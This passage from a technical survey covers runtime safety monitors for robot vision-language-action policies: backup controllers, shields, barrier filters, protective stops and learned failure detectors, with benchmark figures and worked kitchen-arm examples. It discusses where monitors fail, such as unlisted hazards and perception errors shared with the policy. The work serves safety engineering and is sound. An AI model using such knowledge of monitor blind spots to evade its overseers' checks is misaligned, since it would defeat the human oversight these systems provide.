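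Yang and colleagues also ran the monitors alongside ACT, an imitation-learning policy, on 14 simulated laboratory tasks. The monitors intervened in less than 0.5% of control steps, and success rates rose slightly or moderately on every task. The largest gain was in heating a liquid, from 33.3% to 46.7%, but results on that task varied by 10 points or more between random seeds, so some of the gain may be due to chance. In a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the full system intervened in 3.2% of steps, success rose from 10% to 40%, and violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. When components were used alone on the pouring task, a filter with fixed limits on joint positions and speeds helped most, and this filter does not depend on the translated rules.

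In the 14 tasks, LabGuard's own safety layer counted the violations. Yang and colleagues describe the scorer in the pouring test as independent of that layer, but according to their appendix, it ran the same compiled checks afterwards on the recorded trajectories. Using the same checks allows a fair comparison with an unmonitored policy, but it cannot reveal a harm that the rules leave out. No outside observer or real laboratory was involved.

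### Specifications written for a benchmark

Benchmark designers have an easier task, because they can choose the scene, the task and the rule together. ManiGuard, the benchmark of simulated household tasks, contains 200 base tasks in six families. Peng and colleagues attach a formula over finite traces to each task and keep it separate from the goal, so a robot can succeed unsafely or fail safely. In plain words, some of the formulas are:

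| Task | Safety rule |
|---|---|
| Fetch an object from a crowded table | always: the object and its neighbours stay upright and nobody drops them |
| Carry a filled container through the clutter | as above, and always: no spill |
| Close a jar, then move it | the jar stays on the table until closed; always: upright and not dropped |
| Wipe a dish, then pour food into it | always: the robot neither touches nor drops the food |

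The jar rule uses a weak "until", which doesn't require the jar ever to be closed, so a robot that leaves the jar alone breaks no rule.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on demonstrations that had passed the same monitors. The best completed its task without a violation in 29.8% of runs and the worst in 7.5%. Between 6 and 21% of their successful runs broke the safety rule. A benchmark that scores only success would miss these violations. Of the runs in which a fine-tuned policy touched a task object, 21 to 42% contained a violation.

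Including the safety rule in the policy's instructions during both training and testing had mixed effects. Among runs in which the VLA π0.5 touched an object, stating the rule in English raised the share without violations from 61% to 74% on the jar task but lowered it from 70% to 62% on a task that involved unstacking objects. Evidently, including a rule in a policy's instructions does not ensure that the policy will follow it, so a separate check remains necessary.

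These figures depend on how the benchmark defines its terms. "Upright" means tilted less than 45 degrees for an object in the clutter and less than 15 degrees for a container of liquid. A "spill" means losing more than 15% of the liquid, so if a robot carrying 200 ml of hot tea poured 30 ml over someone's hand, the benchmark would not count it as a spill. In the dish-wiping task, wiping the dish first is part of the goal rather than a safety rule, so a robot that pours food into a dirty dish fails the task but counts as safe. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a "safe" label means only that the run violated none of the rules they encoded.

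They also compared simulation with a physical robot arm in 12 matched conditions. Success rates in the two settings correlated strongly (0.91, where 1 is a perfect match), but violation rates hardly correlated (0.09). A human operator judged the physical runs because the monitors can read only the simulator's state, so the mismatch in violation rates could come from the change of judge as well as differences in physics.

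### Hazards that no rule covers

The simplest gap is a hazard that nobody listed. ISO says in the introduction to ISO 10218-2 that it cannot list every significant hazard because robot applications vary so much. It also says that a small payload such as a hot metal bolt can be harmful, while a large box of paper tissues is harmless. The tea rule has this gap. It limits distance and speed but doesn't cover what the arm is carrying, so the arm could approach at 0.2 m/s and tip the cup over the person's lap while satisfying the rule throughout. The arm could also leave the cup at the edge of the counter, within reach of a child.

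Even a hazard on the list may depend on something that no sensor measures. The tea can scald only if it is hot enough, and a typical robot arm has no thermometer. LabGuard's rule about acid and bleach depends on what each container holds. The simulator supplies this information, but in a real laboratory two clear liquids look the same on camera, and a label may be missing or wrong.

Other harms are hard to express as a condition at all. Suppose the kitchen robot passes someone a knife, blade first. The arm moves slowly, keeps a firm grip and drops nothing, so it satisfies every rule discussed so far. A new rule might require the blade to point away from the receiving hand. The monitor would then have to identify the blade, determine which hand will take the knife and predict where that hand will be. The rule would still allow the blade to pass close to a second person on the way. Scissors,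 a skewer and a broken glass would each need a different version of the rule.

The rule "Hand over objects safely" would cover all of these cases, but a monitor cannot compute it. A narrower rule can be computed but misses some of the harm. A learned model could perhaps recognise a dangerous handover from images, but an investigator would have no written condition to check.

### When perception supplies the facts

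A rule also needs correct facts. In formal methods, a labelling function supplies them. Peng and colleagues and Manganaris and colleagues both define this function as a map from each state of the system to the propositions that are true in it. In a real kitchen, a trained neural network usually decides whether an image contains a person or an upright cup. An auditor may therefore be able to read the whole rule but find the network that supplies its facts as hard to inspect as the policy.

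Suppose the detector misses a person bending down behind an open refrigerator door and reports the nearest person as 2 m away. The monitor finds the tea rule satisfied with a large margin. The log contains this distance, so an investigator who recomputes the verdict gets the same result. The recomputation shows only that the monitor applied its rule correctly to a wrong distance. To discover the error, the investigator needs the camera images or conflicting data from a second sensor.

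The danger is greater if the policy and the monitor use the same cameras, because whatever hides the person from one may hide them from the other. The monitor would then fail just when the policy most needed checking. The written rule still helps to locate the fault, because the investigator can compare a recorded distance with an image and find that the distance was wrong.

### Reducing the gaps

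One remedy is an independent sensor that does not have to recognise anything. A light curtain, for example, is a row of light beams across an opening. It trips when an object interrupts the beams, whether or not the object looks like a person. Engineers can calculate the extra distance needed to allow for the curtain's limits. *Toward Certified Functional Safety* gives this allowance, C, as 8(d − 14) mm for a curtain that detects objects d millimetres wide, so a 30 mm curtain needs an extra 128 mm.

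Parma and colleagues report that manufacturers have begun to offer systems with certified real-time tracking of people since the technical specification IEC TS 61496-4-3 came out in 2022. In their experiments, a camera tracked 18 points on the body and a radar sensor separately checked the person's position. Such sensors can support a rule about distance, but they help little with checking conditions such as "cup upright" or "blade towards the hand", for which the robot still relies on its ordinary perception.

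Another remedy is to assume the worst when information is missing. The monitor can treat an unidentified moving object as a person, a failed reading as a person nearby, and every cup as full and hot. It can also add an error margin to each measured distance, preferably one calibrated on data.

However, caution reduces productivity. Parma and colleagues compared controllers on a simulated, repeated pick-and-place task using recorded human movements. The classical speed limit, which assumes that a person keeps approaching at constant speed, slowed the arm to 15% of its planned pace on average, and the arm completed 41 laps in 15,000 seconds. With a controller that also used the person's measured acceleration and could move the arm out of the way, the arm completed 994 laps in the same time. To do so, it moved far from the planned path, which creates a risk of hitting something else.

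Finally, people can revise the rules after an incident or a near miss. If the tea scalds someone, the operators can replace the 0.5 m threshold with the distance-dependent speed limit. They can then run the new rule over old logs to see how often it would have slowed the arm and which earlier close calls it would have caught. This works only if the robot recorded the quantities that the rule uses. They could not test a rule about the cup's tilt, for example, on logs that contain only distances and speeds.

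## What happens when the monitor finds a violation?

When the monitor finds a violation, a backup controller can take over, a shield can block unsafe actions, a filter can adjust the policy's command, or the robot can stop. Each response must begin before any harm occurs, so the monitor usually checks where the policy's next action would lead. To compare these responses, suppose the arm carrying the tea moves at 0.6 m/s straight towards a closed cupboard door, which, unlike a person, stays still. As before, the arm can brake at 2 m/s².

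### Switching to a backup controller

In the Simplex architecture, the backup controller must take over while it can still prevent the harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the states where this is possible. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. The recoverable set contains the admissible states from which the backup can keep the system in that set forever.

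If the backup simply brakes, the arm needs v²/4 metres to stop from speed v, which is 9 cm at 0.6 m/s. The recoverable states are those in which the door is at least that far away. An arm moving at 0.6 m/s only 5 cm from the door has touched nothing, so its state is admissible, but no backup with these brakes can stop it in time. Which states are recoverable also depends on the backup. If a full cup limits braking to 1 m/s², the arm needs 18 cm to stop from the same speed.

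*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) requires the monitor to switch to the backup if the proposed action could reach an unsafe state during the next control period, or an unrecoverable state at the end of it. Suppose the monitor decides every 0.1 seconds. At 16 cm from the door, the policy proposes to continue at 0.6 m/s. That would bring the arm to 10 cm, which is recoverable, so the monitor allows it. At 10 cm, the same proposal would bring the arm to 4 cm, which is unrecoverable, so the backup takes over and the arm stops 1 cm short of the door. A monitor that checked only the current state would have allowed the second proposal too, and the arm would have hit the door at about 0.45 m/s even while braking.

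A system that starts in a recoverable state and follows this condition stays safe, whatever the policy proposes. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) formalises the Simplex architecture while treating the untrusted component as a black box. The proof relies on the rest of the system instead. The braking model must be right, and the monitor and the backup must both run in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) automates proofs that the monitor checks often enough and that the system recovers within a set time.

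The calculation must also include how fast the robots are approaching each other. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) compared two warning signals on the same trajectories of 20 and 30 robots. Checking only the distances along the backup's path gave a warning in the two seconds before 67.0 to 76.9% of separation breaches, with a median lead of 0.10 to 0.15 seconds. Also checking the robots' approach speed raised these figures to 97.8 to 100% of breaches and 0.85 seconds.

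For most robots, no formula as simple as v²/4 describes the recoverable set. Engineers can compute an approximation in advance, which is quick to check but may trigger the backup too early, or they can do more of the computation while the robot runs. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the monitor simulates the policy's planned inputs at every step and stores a sequence that leads back to a region where the backup can take over. If the policy later becomes faulty, the robot replays the stored sequence and then hands control to the backup. The method handles temporal-logic rules as well as distances, but it needs a good model of the robot and enough computing time for repeated simulations.

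### Switches that latch

After switching to the backup controller, the system needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If control returns as soon as the state looks safe, the robot may alternate rapidly between the two controllers. A latching switch prevents this by staying with the backup until something resets it, but a brief disturbance can then disable a policy that was about to recover. For example, an arm that picks up a fuller cup than expected might dip for 0.2 seconds before correcting itself. If the dip trips a latching switch, the arm stands still until someone resets the switch.

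*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) shows in simulation that a runtime shield can stop a spacecraft's learned controller from recovering from a fault it could handle. The controller identifies the failed actuator in flight and recovers from 97.8% of faults in which an actuator pushes the wrong way, provided the faults are within the range it met in training. The shield enforces nine temporal-logic rules, and when it latches into a safe hold, it can suppress the controller.

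Shojaei's remedy is to give the controller a deadline for recovery, set by split conformal prediction. For example, if engineers have timed 99 recoveries and accept a 5% error rate, they set the deadline at the 95th shortest time. A new recovery under similar conditions will exceed that deadline at most 5% of the time. With this kind of deadline certificate, Shojaei's controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught failures to recover.

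The deadline limits how often the shield interrupts a recovery that would have succeeded, but by itself it does not limit the harm that could occur during the wait. If the arm will leave its recoverable set in 0.1 seconds, a deadline of 0.4 seconds is too late, so the switch would have to trip at the deadline or before the arm leaves the set, whichever comes first. The deadline is also reliable only if new recoveries resemble past ones. For faults beyond the training range, a retrained version of Shojaei's controller scored only 57 to 67%.

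### Shields

A shield leaves the policy in control but blocks individual actions. It relies on a table or automaton that engineers compute in advance using reactive synthesis, a branch of formal methods. Manganaris and colleagues describe reactive synthesis as generating programs that are correct by construction and keep responding to inputs from their environment.

To build the table, software first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks any state from which every available action leads to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield blocks every action that leads to a marked state.

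Suppose the software divides the distance to the door into cells of 5 cm. The arm's speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step, the arm can change its speed by one and then moves. Reaching distance zero is a collision. An arm at distance 1 and speed 2 has not collided yet, but it will hit the door even if it slows down, so the software marks that state as bad as well. The shield then contains rows like these:

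| Distance | Speed | Slow down | Keep speed | Speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | allowed | allowed | unavailable |
| 3 | 2 | allowed | blocked | unavailable |
| 3 | 1 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| 2 | 1 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| 1 | 1 | allowed | blocked | blocked |

The same table can handle an ordering rule if it has another column for the automaton's current state. For the rule against tilting the cup before it is over the table, the shield blocks "tilt" while the automaton is in its waiting state.

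The guarantee holds if the table includes everything the surroundings can do and the robot correctly identifies its current row. A person who moves faster than the table allows for can put the arm in a state with no safe action. The table can also get too large, since ten quantities with 20 values each already give about ten trillion states. A VLA outputs continuous motions, so engineers would also have to round its actions to the table's categories. Shields therefore seem better suited to decisions such as whether to pour or open the gripper than to controlling the speed of every joint.

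### Filtering with a control barrier function

A barrier filter works directly on continuous commands. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state x so that the safe set is

h(x) ≥ 0

The filter lets h fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero. For a command u, it requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary, h may therefore not fall at all. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's command:

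minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Researchers have already put such filters on VLAs. *VLSA* (2025) represents the robot's hand and the obstacles as ellipsoids and builds h from the camera images and the instruction. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites earlier filters that prevent collisions or enforce constraints based on the meaning of objects in the scene.

Let x be the arm's distance from the cupboard door in metres and u its commanded speed towards the door. The arm must stay at least 10 cm away, so h = x − 0.10 and dh/dt = −u. With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes u ≤ 2(x − 0.10).

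| Distance (m) | Speed limit (m/s) | Policy's command (m/s) | Executed command (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

If the policy also commands a sideways speed of 0.2 m/s, the filter does not change that speed, because moving sideways does not bring the arm closer to the door.

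The arm must be able to follow the altered command. With the factor 2 in α, the filter never requires braking harder than 1.2 m/s². With a factor of 5, the equations would look just as safe, but the filter would not intervene until the arm was 22 cm from the door, and would then require braking at 3 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver.

The filter also has to run often enough. The condition applies at every instant, but *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) notes that continuous evaluation takes too much computation, so real systems check at intervals. In this example, a check every 0.1 seconds is enough. If the filter ran only once per one-second action chunk, it could approve 0.40 m/s when the arm was 30 cm from the door, and the arm would reach the door after 0.75 seconds, before the next check.

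Moving obstacles are harder. If a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the limit becomes 2(x − 0.10) − 1.6. At 30 cm this is −1.2, so the arm must retreat at 1.2 m/s. If it cannot, the optimisation has no solution and the robot needs another response. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a fixed order of fallbacks: brake, back up to the last state that had an acceptable action, search again for a plan, and ask a human operator to take over. It also recommends reporting the collision rate together with how often the robot uses each fallback, because a robot that avoids collisions by constantly stopping is not useful.

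A filter that works perfectly may still leave the task unfinished. The closest safe action keeps the arm near the door but does not guide it around the obstacle. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) identifies this weakness in filters on VLAs. Its method keeps the safety constraint and adds a preference for actions that lead around the obstacle and back to the task. An investigator would then need both h and the suggested route to recompute the command.

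Altering the robot's motion can also make the policy perform worse. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested a filter based on a learned barrier function on a physical robot handling a bag. The filter prevented unsafe behaviour and restricted the robot less than a switching filter did, but in one set-up it occasionally pushed the robot into situations unlike the policy's training data, and task success fell.

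### Protective stops and their dangers

A protective stop requires the least information about the policy because it ignores the policy's command. It is often the best response for a fixed industrial arm. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a monitored stop, specified in ISO/TS 15066, that holds the robot still while an operator is present and allows it to resume automatically under defined conditions. The guarantee holds only if the robot stops within the expected distance and the stopped state is safe.

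Stopping may not be safe if the robot is holding something. If the monitor cuts all power, an electromagnetic gripper drops its load, and an arm without mechanical brakes sags. Keeping the power on avoids both, but if the arm has pinned a person's hand against a counter, holding its position keeps the hand trapped. *Physical AI* therefore calls for a hazard analysis of each system, with checks that its sensors, motors and load supports can carry out the chosen fallback.

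How the robot stops also matters. If we ignore sloshing, braking at 2 m/s² tilts the surface of the tea by about 12 degrees and raises it by roughly 8 mm at the side of a cup 8 cm wide. An emergency stop at 10 m/s² would raise it by about 4 cm and could throw hot tea over the person the stop was meant to protect.

A humanoid robot may fall when its power is cut. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* contrasts humanoids with machines that can remain in a safe state without energy or computation. A humanoid needs a working controller to stay upright, so a controller failure can make it fall even after it has stopped. Braking too hard can also make it fall.

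*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies recoverable sets to this problem. Its fallback controller brings the robot to a stable standing posture with both feet on the ground. A neural network learns which states allow this, so that the robot can stay within them in case someone presses the emergency stop. The method ran on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. During a fast run or a jump, the robot may be unable to stop upright, and *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) argues that a controlled fall can then be better. Its system combines two learned estimates over a short window to choose between stopping and falling.

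Because these monitors are learned, an investigator has no written rule to check their verdicts against. *Toward Certified Functional Safety* says that a learned stoppability monitor may reduce the risk but does not by itself provide the failure rates that certification requires.

### What each response leaves on record

To trace an intervention, an investigator needs the rule that applied, the action the policy proposed and the action the robot executed. For the arm with the tea, the entries might look like this:

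| Response | Rule and state | Proposed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller | next state must be recoverable; 0.10 m from door | continue at 0.60 m/s | brake at 2 m/s² |
| Shield | row for distance 3, speed 2 | keep speed | slow down |
| Barrier filter | u ≤ 2(x − 0.10); x = 0.30 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| Protective stop | separation below 0.91 m | 0.60 m/s | stop, motors on |

A shield's log entry is the easiest to check, because the investigator only has to look up one row of a table. If the table allowed several actions, the log must also record why one was chosen. A barrier filter may change the command slightly at every step, so its log has no obvious moment of intervention, and the number of interventions means little unless the operators state how large a change qualifies as one.

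After the robot switches to the backup, the log stops recording the policy's proposed actions unless the robot keeps running the policy without acting on its output. Those proposed actions could show whether the policy was about to recover. A stop that cuts power can also end the recording, so the recorder needs its own power supply to log how the arm came to rest.

### A simulated governance layer

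One piece of software between a robot's planner and its controllers can perform several of these functions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a runtime governance layer. It checks each request before execution, monitors the execution, starts a recovery if something goes wrong and lets a person intervene. It records the original proposal, the rule decisions, the alerts, the interventions and the outcome.

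Qin and colleagues tested the layer only in simulation, using a robot arm on a mobile base. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of method and task. Half the trials contained an unauthorised request, such as a request to enter a forbidden zone. The others introduced a violation during execution, such as excessive force or a person coming too close.

| Measure | Fixed rules before execution | AutoRT-style check | RoboGuard-style check | Governance layer |
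|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions intercepted | 59.5% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Runtime violations detected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Unsafe continuation after a violation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |

AutoRT screens a robot's proposed tasks against a written "constitution", and RoboGuard checks plans in two stages. Qin and colleagues reimplemented both designs to compare them with the new layer. All three methods intercepted the same share of unauthorised actions, so the new layer was no better at checking actions before execution. The two reimplementations had no runtime monitoring, so their detection rates were necessarily zero.

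The 61.3% figure is little evidence of how well a real monitor would perform, because the simulated monitor detected each violation at random, with a probability the researchers had set in advance for each type of environment. The probabilities were 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.60. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and show that detection rises from 0 to 96.4% as they raise the setting from 0 to 1. Even with the setting at 0, unsafe continuation was 79.6% rather than 100%, so part of the improvement must come from something other than detection.

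The layer detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, the lowest rate of the six violation types. The simulation ignored the proximity alarm except in the environment designated as shared with people, so a wrong environment setting in the kitchen could switch off the most important check. The layer produced no false rejections. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the clear line between permitted and forbidden requests in their simulation, and they expect some false rejections in real use.

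The layer also assumes that the robot works through separate, named skills such as "grasp object", each with declared permissions and risks. A VLA that turns images directly into motion doesn't request skills by name. Qin and colleagues say the layer would have to limit speeds and positions for these policies instead, which they leave to future work. If the layer crashes, all actions halt by default, which they warn could cause failures in time-critical operations.

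## How do learned failure detectors work, and how reliable are they?

A learned failure detector computes a score at every step of a run and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Nobody has to list the possible failures in advance. For example, the kitchen robot's operators have no rule about a cup slowly slipping out of the gripper, but the score may still rise because the run no longer resembles the successful ones.

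### Task failure and safety violation

Most of these detectors predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt someone. Suppose the arm carries the tea past the person at full speed and sets the cup down in the right place. A developer who trains a detector on task outcomes labels the whole run as normal because the task succeeded, even though the cup passed close to the person's face. Training then lowers the detector's failure score for this behaviour. Conversely, an arm that stops halfway and holds the cup level has failed at its task without endangering anyone. Successful but unsafe runs are not rare, as ManiGuard's tests showed.

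Researchers' definitions of failure confirm this focus. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) labels a moment as a failure once the robot no longer makes meaningful progress, for instance because it has missed the object, got stuck or begun to move at random. In the robot tests in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026), a run counts as failed if the robot doesn't finish within 35 planning steps or if someone ends the run early for safety. This definition groups slow runs with dangerous ones, so a detection rate based on it doesn't show how many of the dangerous runs the detector caught.

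Developers could use safety labels instead. They would then need recordings of robots endangering people, or convincing simulations of them.

### Scores from the policy's internal features

While a VLA computes an action chunk, its layers produce long lists of numbers called internal features. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted these features for the VLA π0-FAST on a set of simulated tasks. The features from failed runs of different tasks ended up in the same region of the plot. In one run, the features moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

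SAFE therefore trains a small network to turn the features of the VLA's last layer into a failure score. One version gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values over the run. The other is a recurrent network, which passes information from step to step. Training either version requires recordings of successful and failed runs, with one label per run, and usually takes less than a minute. Scoring adds less than a millisecond per step, under 1% of the time π0 or π0-FAST takes to compute its actions.

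A run that ends in failure usually begins normally, but because each run has only one label, SAFE's training treats those early steps as failures too. Ma and colleagues first train a detector on rough automatic labels, based on how much consecutive action chunks disagree and how large the actions are. They then ask people to mark the moment of failure only in the runs the detector is least certain about. They report better detection on three VLAs in simulation.

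*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li et al., 2026) keeps the single label but changes the training objective. It trains the detector to give failed runs a higher peak score than successful runs, and to make a failed run's average score higher after its sharpest rise than before it. The detector's balanced accuracy was up to 11.7% higher than that of the best comparable classifier. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so guessing gives 50%.

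*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) works from camera images instead of the policy's features. It trains one network to score the current images and another to predict how the proposed action chunk will change the representation behind that score. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted score is too high, so it can warn before the robot executes a harmful chunk. For training, the target score in a failed run rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This avoids marking failures by hand, but it is a crude guess about when the run went wrong.

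### Novelty scores from successful runs

Failed runs are expensive to collect, and no collection covers every way to fail. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train their detector, FAIL-Detect, on successful runs alone and treat unfamiliar situations as signs of failure. Their most consistent score of unfamiliarity uses a network that learns to convert observations from successful runs into random noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. The score is the squared length of the resulting noise vector, which tends to be greater for unfamiliar observations.

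Another of their scores uses random network distillation. Developers fix one network with random weights and train a second to copy its outputs on data from successful runs. The second network copies less accurately as new data differ more from those runs, so the copying error serves as the score.

The noise-based score takes about 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step on a workstation graphics card. Xu and colleagues report an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. These averages use whichever score did best in each setting, but an operator would have to choose one in advance. Each policy was trained for only one task.

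Unfamiliarity is a weaker sign of failure for a generalist policy, because such a policy regularly encounters new instructions and objects. Gu and colleagues adapted both scores to the internal features of VLAs and gave them failed runs as well. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. On tasks outside the training set, the two scores had AUCs of 53% and 47% with OpenVLA, where chance is 50%.

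### Disagreement between predictions

A detector can also look for signs of failure in the policy's own actions. Successive action chunks overlap, so the policy predicts many actions twice, once from an older observation and once from a newer one. If the two predictions differ greatly, the policy may be behaving erratically. Agia's detector, STAC, samples many chunks at each step and measures the statistical distance between predictions from consecutive steps where they overlap. Comparing only one chunk with the next could mistake a harmless change of plan for a fault, because a policy may have several good ways to continue. STAC adds up the distances over the run and needs no examples of failed runs.

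Drawing many chunks is slow. Xu and colleagues drew 256 at each step, which took 1.45 seconds, and in nearly all their simulated settings STAC's alarm came, on average, after a successful run would have ended. Gu and colleagues found that with VLAs, drawing even ten chunks made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

A robot can also make the same mistake consistently. If the arm smoothly carries the tea to the wrong table, its successive predictions agree. Agia therefore pairs STAC with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing. These checks also take time. Park and colleagues report that their detector was 13.1% more accurate than a monitor based on a vision-language model and ran more than 2,000 times as fast.

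Lee and Har measure disagreement between slightly different versions of the policy. They add small random changes to some of the VLA's weights to make four altered copies, then give the original and the copies the same observation and starting noise. The score is the variance of the predicted actions, averaged over the last five planning steps. The robot executes only the original's actions. If the training data clearly determine what to do in a situation, small changes to the weights should hardly affect the predicted actions.

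This method trains no extra network, but every altered copy requires another pass through part or all of the VLA. Lee and Har give no timings. One copy did almost as well as four in simulation, with an average AUC of 85.2 against 86.6, so an operator could avoid much of the extra computation. The size of the changes matters more than the number of copies. The best setting was 0.6 for the simulated robot and 0.1 for the real one, where a setting of 0.3 gave an AUC of only 40, worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose the setting for the real robot with the help of ten failed runs, so the method still needed some failure data.

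Their comparison also shows that the best signal depends on the setting. In 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, altered scenes or objects that looked different, the altered copies had the highest average AUC of the five methods tested. On the real robot, trained to put a green cup in a box and tested with a black cup, random network distillation did best, with 94.8 against 86.2. With one task in a fixed workspace, an unfamiliar observation may well be a sign of failure. However, the robot test had only 50 runs, 20 of them failures.

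### Setting the alarm threshold

Most of these detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, the method behind Shojaei's recovery deadlines for spacecraft. Lee and Har use a simple version. Suppose the operators have 19 recordings of successful tea deliveries held out from training and accept a false alarm in 10% of successful runs.

1. They run the detector on each recording and note the peak, the highest score in the run.
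2. They sort the 19 peaks from lowest to highest.
3. They compute a rank, (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 18, rounding up if the result is not a whole number.
4. They take the 18th smallest peak as the threshold. If the three highest peaks are 0.48, 0.55 and 0.71, the threshold is 0.55.

In a new run, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score exceeds 0.55. If the new run is successful and happens under the same conditions as the other 19, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, so the probability of a false alarm is 2 in 20. This holds for any shape of score distribution and any quality of detector.

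A stricter error rate needs more recordings. At 5%, 19 recordings give a rank of 19, so the threshold is the highest peak. With 18 recordings the rank is still 19, but there is no 19th peak. The stated rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the operators might have collected. With 19 independent runs and a nominal rate of 10%, about one calibration set in twelve gives a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 20%. A larger set reduces this variation.

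SAFE and FAIL-Detect use a threshold that changes during the run. They compute the average score of the calibration runs at each moment and add a margin wide enough for the required share of successful runs to stay below the threshold throughout. SAFE's running total needs this because it can only rise and would eventually cross any fixed threshold. But a changing threshold relies on new runs proceeding at the same pace as the calibration runs. Lee and Har use a constant threshold because a robot in unfamiliar surroundings may work more slowly.

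In either form, the guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs that resemble the calibration runs, but it does not ensure that the detector will catch failures. A detector that output random numbers would satisfy it, raising alarms in 10% of successful runs and about 10% of failed runs of the same length.

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when it meets its guaranteed false-alarm rate. Suppose the kitchen robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and the detector catches 35 of those failures. A 10% false-alarm rate on the other 950 runs produces 95 false alarms, so only 35 of the 130 alarms, or 27%, are correct.

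### Results on seen and unseen tasks

SAFE's detector was trained on runs from the "seen" tasks but none from the "unseen" tasks. The table compares the AUC of the SAFE version that adds up its scores with that of the best competing method. LIBERO-10 is a set of ten long simulated tasks, and SimplerEnv simulates scenes from existing robot datasets.

| VLA and benchmark | SAFE, seen | SAFE, unseen | Best other method, unseen |
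|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 85.3 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 | 74.7 |

SAFE has the best average on unseen tasks, 78.0 against 73.9 for the strongest competitor that covers all four settings. But on LIBERO-10, with both π0-FAST and π0, this version of SAFE lost to the best competitors, which draw several chunks per step, and to a simple measure of distance from stored features, which needs only one. Small differences mean little because each figure averages three random splits of the tasks, with only three unseen tasks per split on LIBERO-10 and one per robot type on SimplerEnv, and some results varied by more than ten points between splits.

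In LIBERO-10, the simulator ends a run when the robot succeeds but lets a failing robot continue until time runs out, so every failed run has the maximum length. A detector could therefore separate failures from successes perfectly just by measuring elapsed time. Gu and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing all runs of a task at the length of its shortest run. Other high scores in this field may also reflect run length, so they are worth checking for a similar correction.

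The results were much worse on a real robot arm. Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. No method, including SAFE, exceeded an AUC of 64 on unseen tasks. A simple baseline that compares features with those of stored runs fell from 80 on seen tasks to 60 on unseen ones. When plotted, the features of failed and successful runs no longer formed clearly separate groups. Gu and colleagues suspect that the failures had little in common because the real tasks were so varied.

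*ReAP* compares its detector with SAFE, also on LIBERO-10. With OpenVLA, ReAP reached a balanced accuracy of 77.0%, against 68.7% for SAFE. Its first alarm in failed runs came 33% of the way through on average, against 64% for SAFE. (A missed failure counts as 100%.) A method that combines novelty with action uncertainty was more accurate, at 80.8%, but its average first alarm came at 81%. With π0, ReAP and SAFE were nearly equally accurate, at 86.5% and 86.9%.

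An early average alarm doesn't by itself show that a detector works well, because one that raises alarms indiscriminately also raises them early. STAC's average alarm with π0 came 24% of the way through the run, but its balanced accuracy was only 57.8%.

### Distribution shift after calibration

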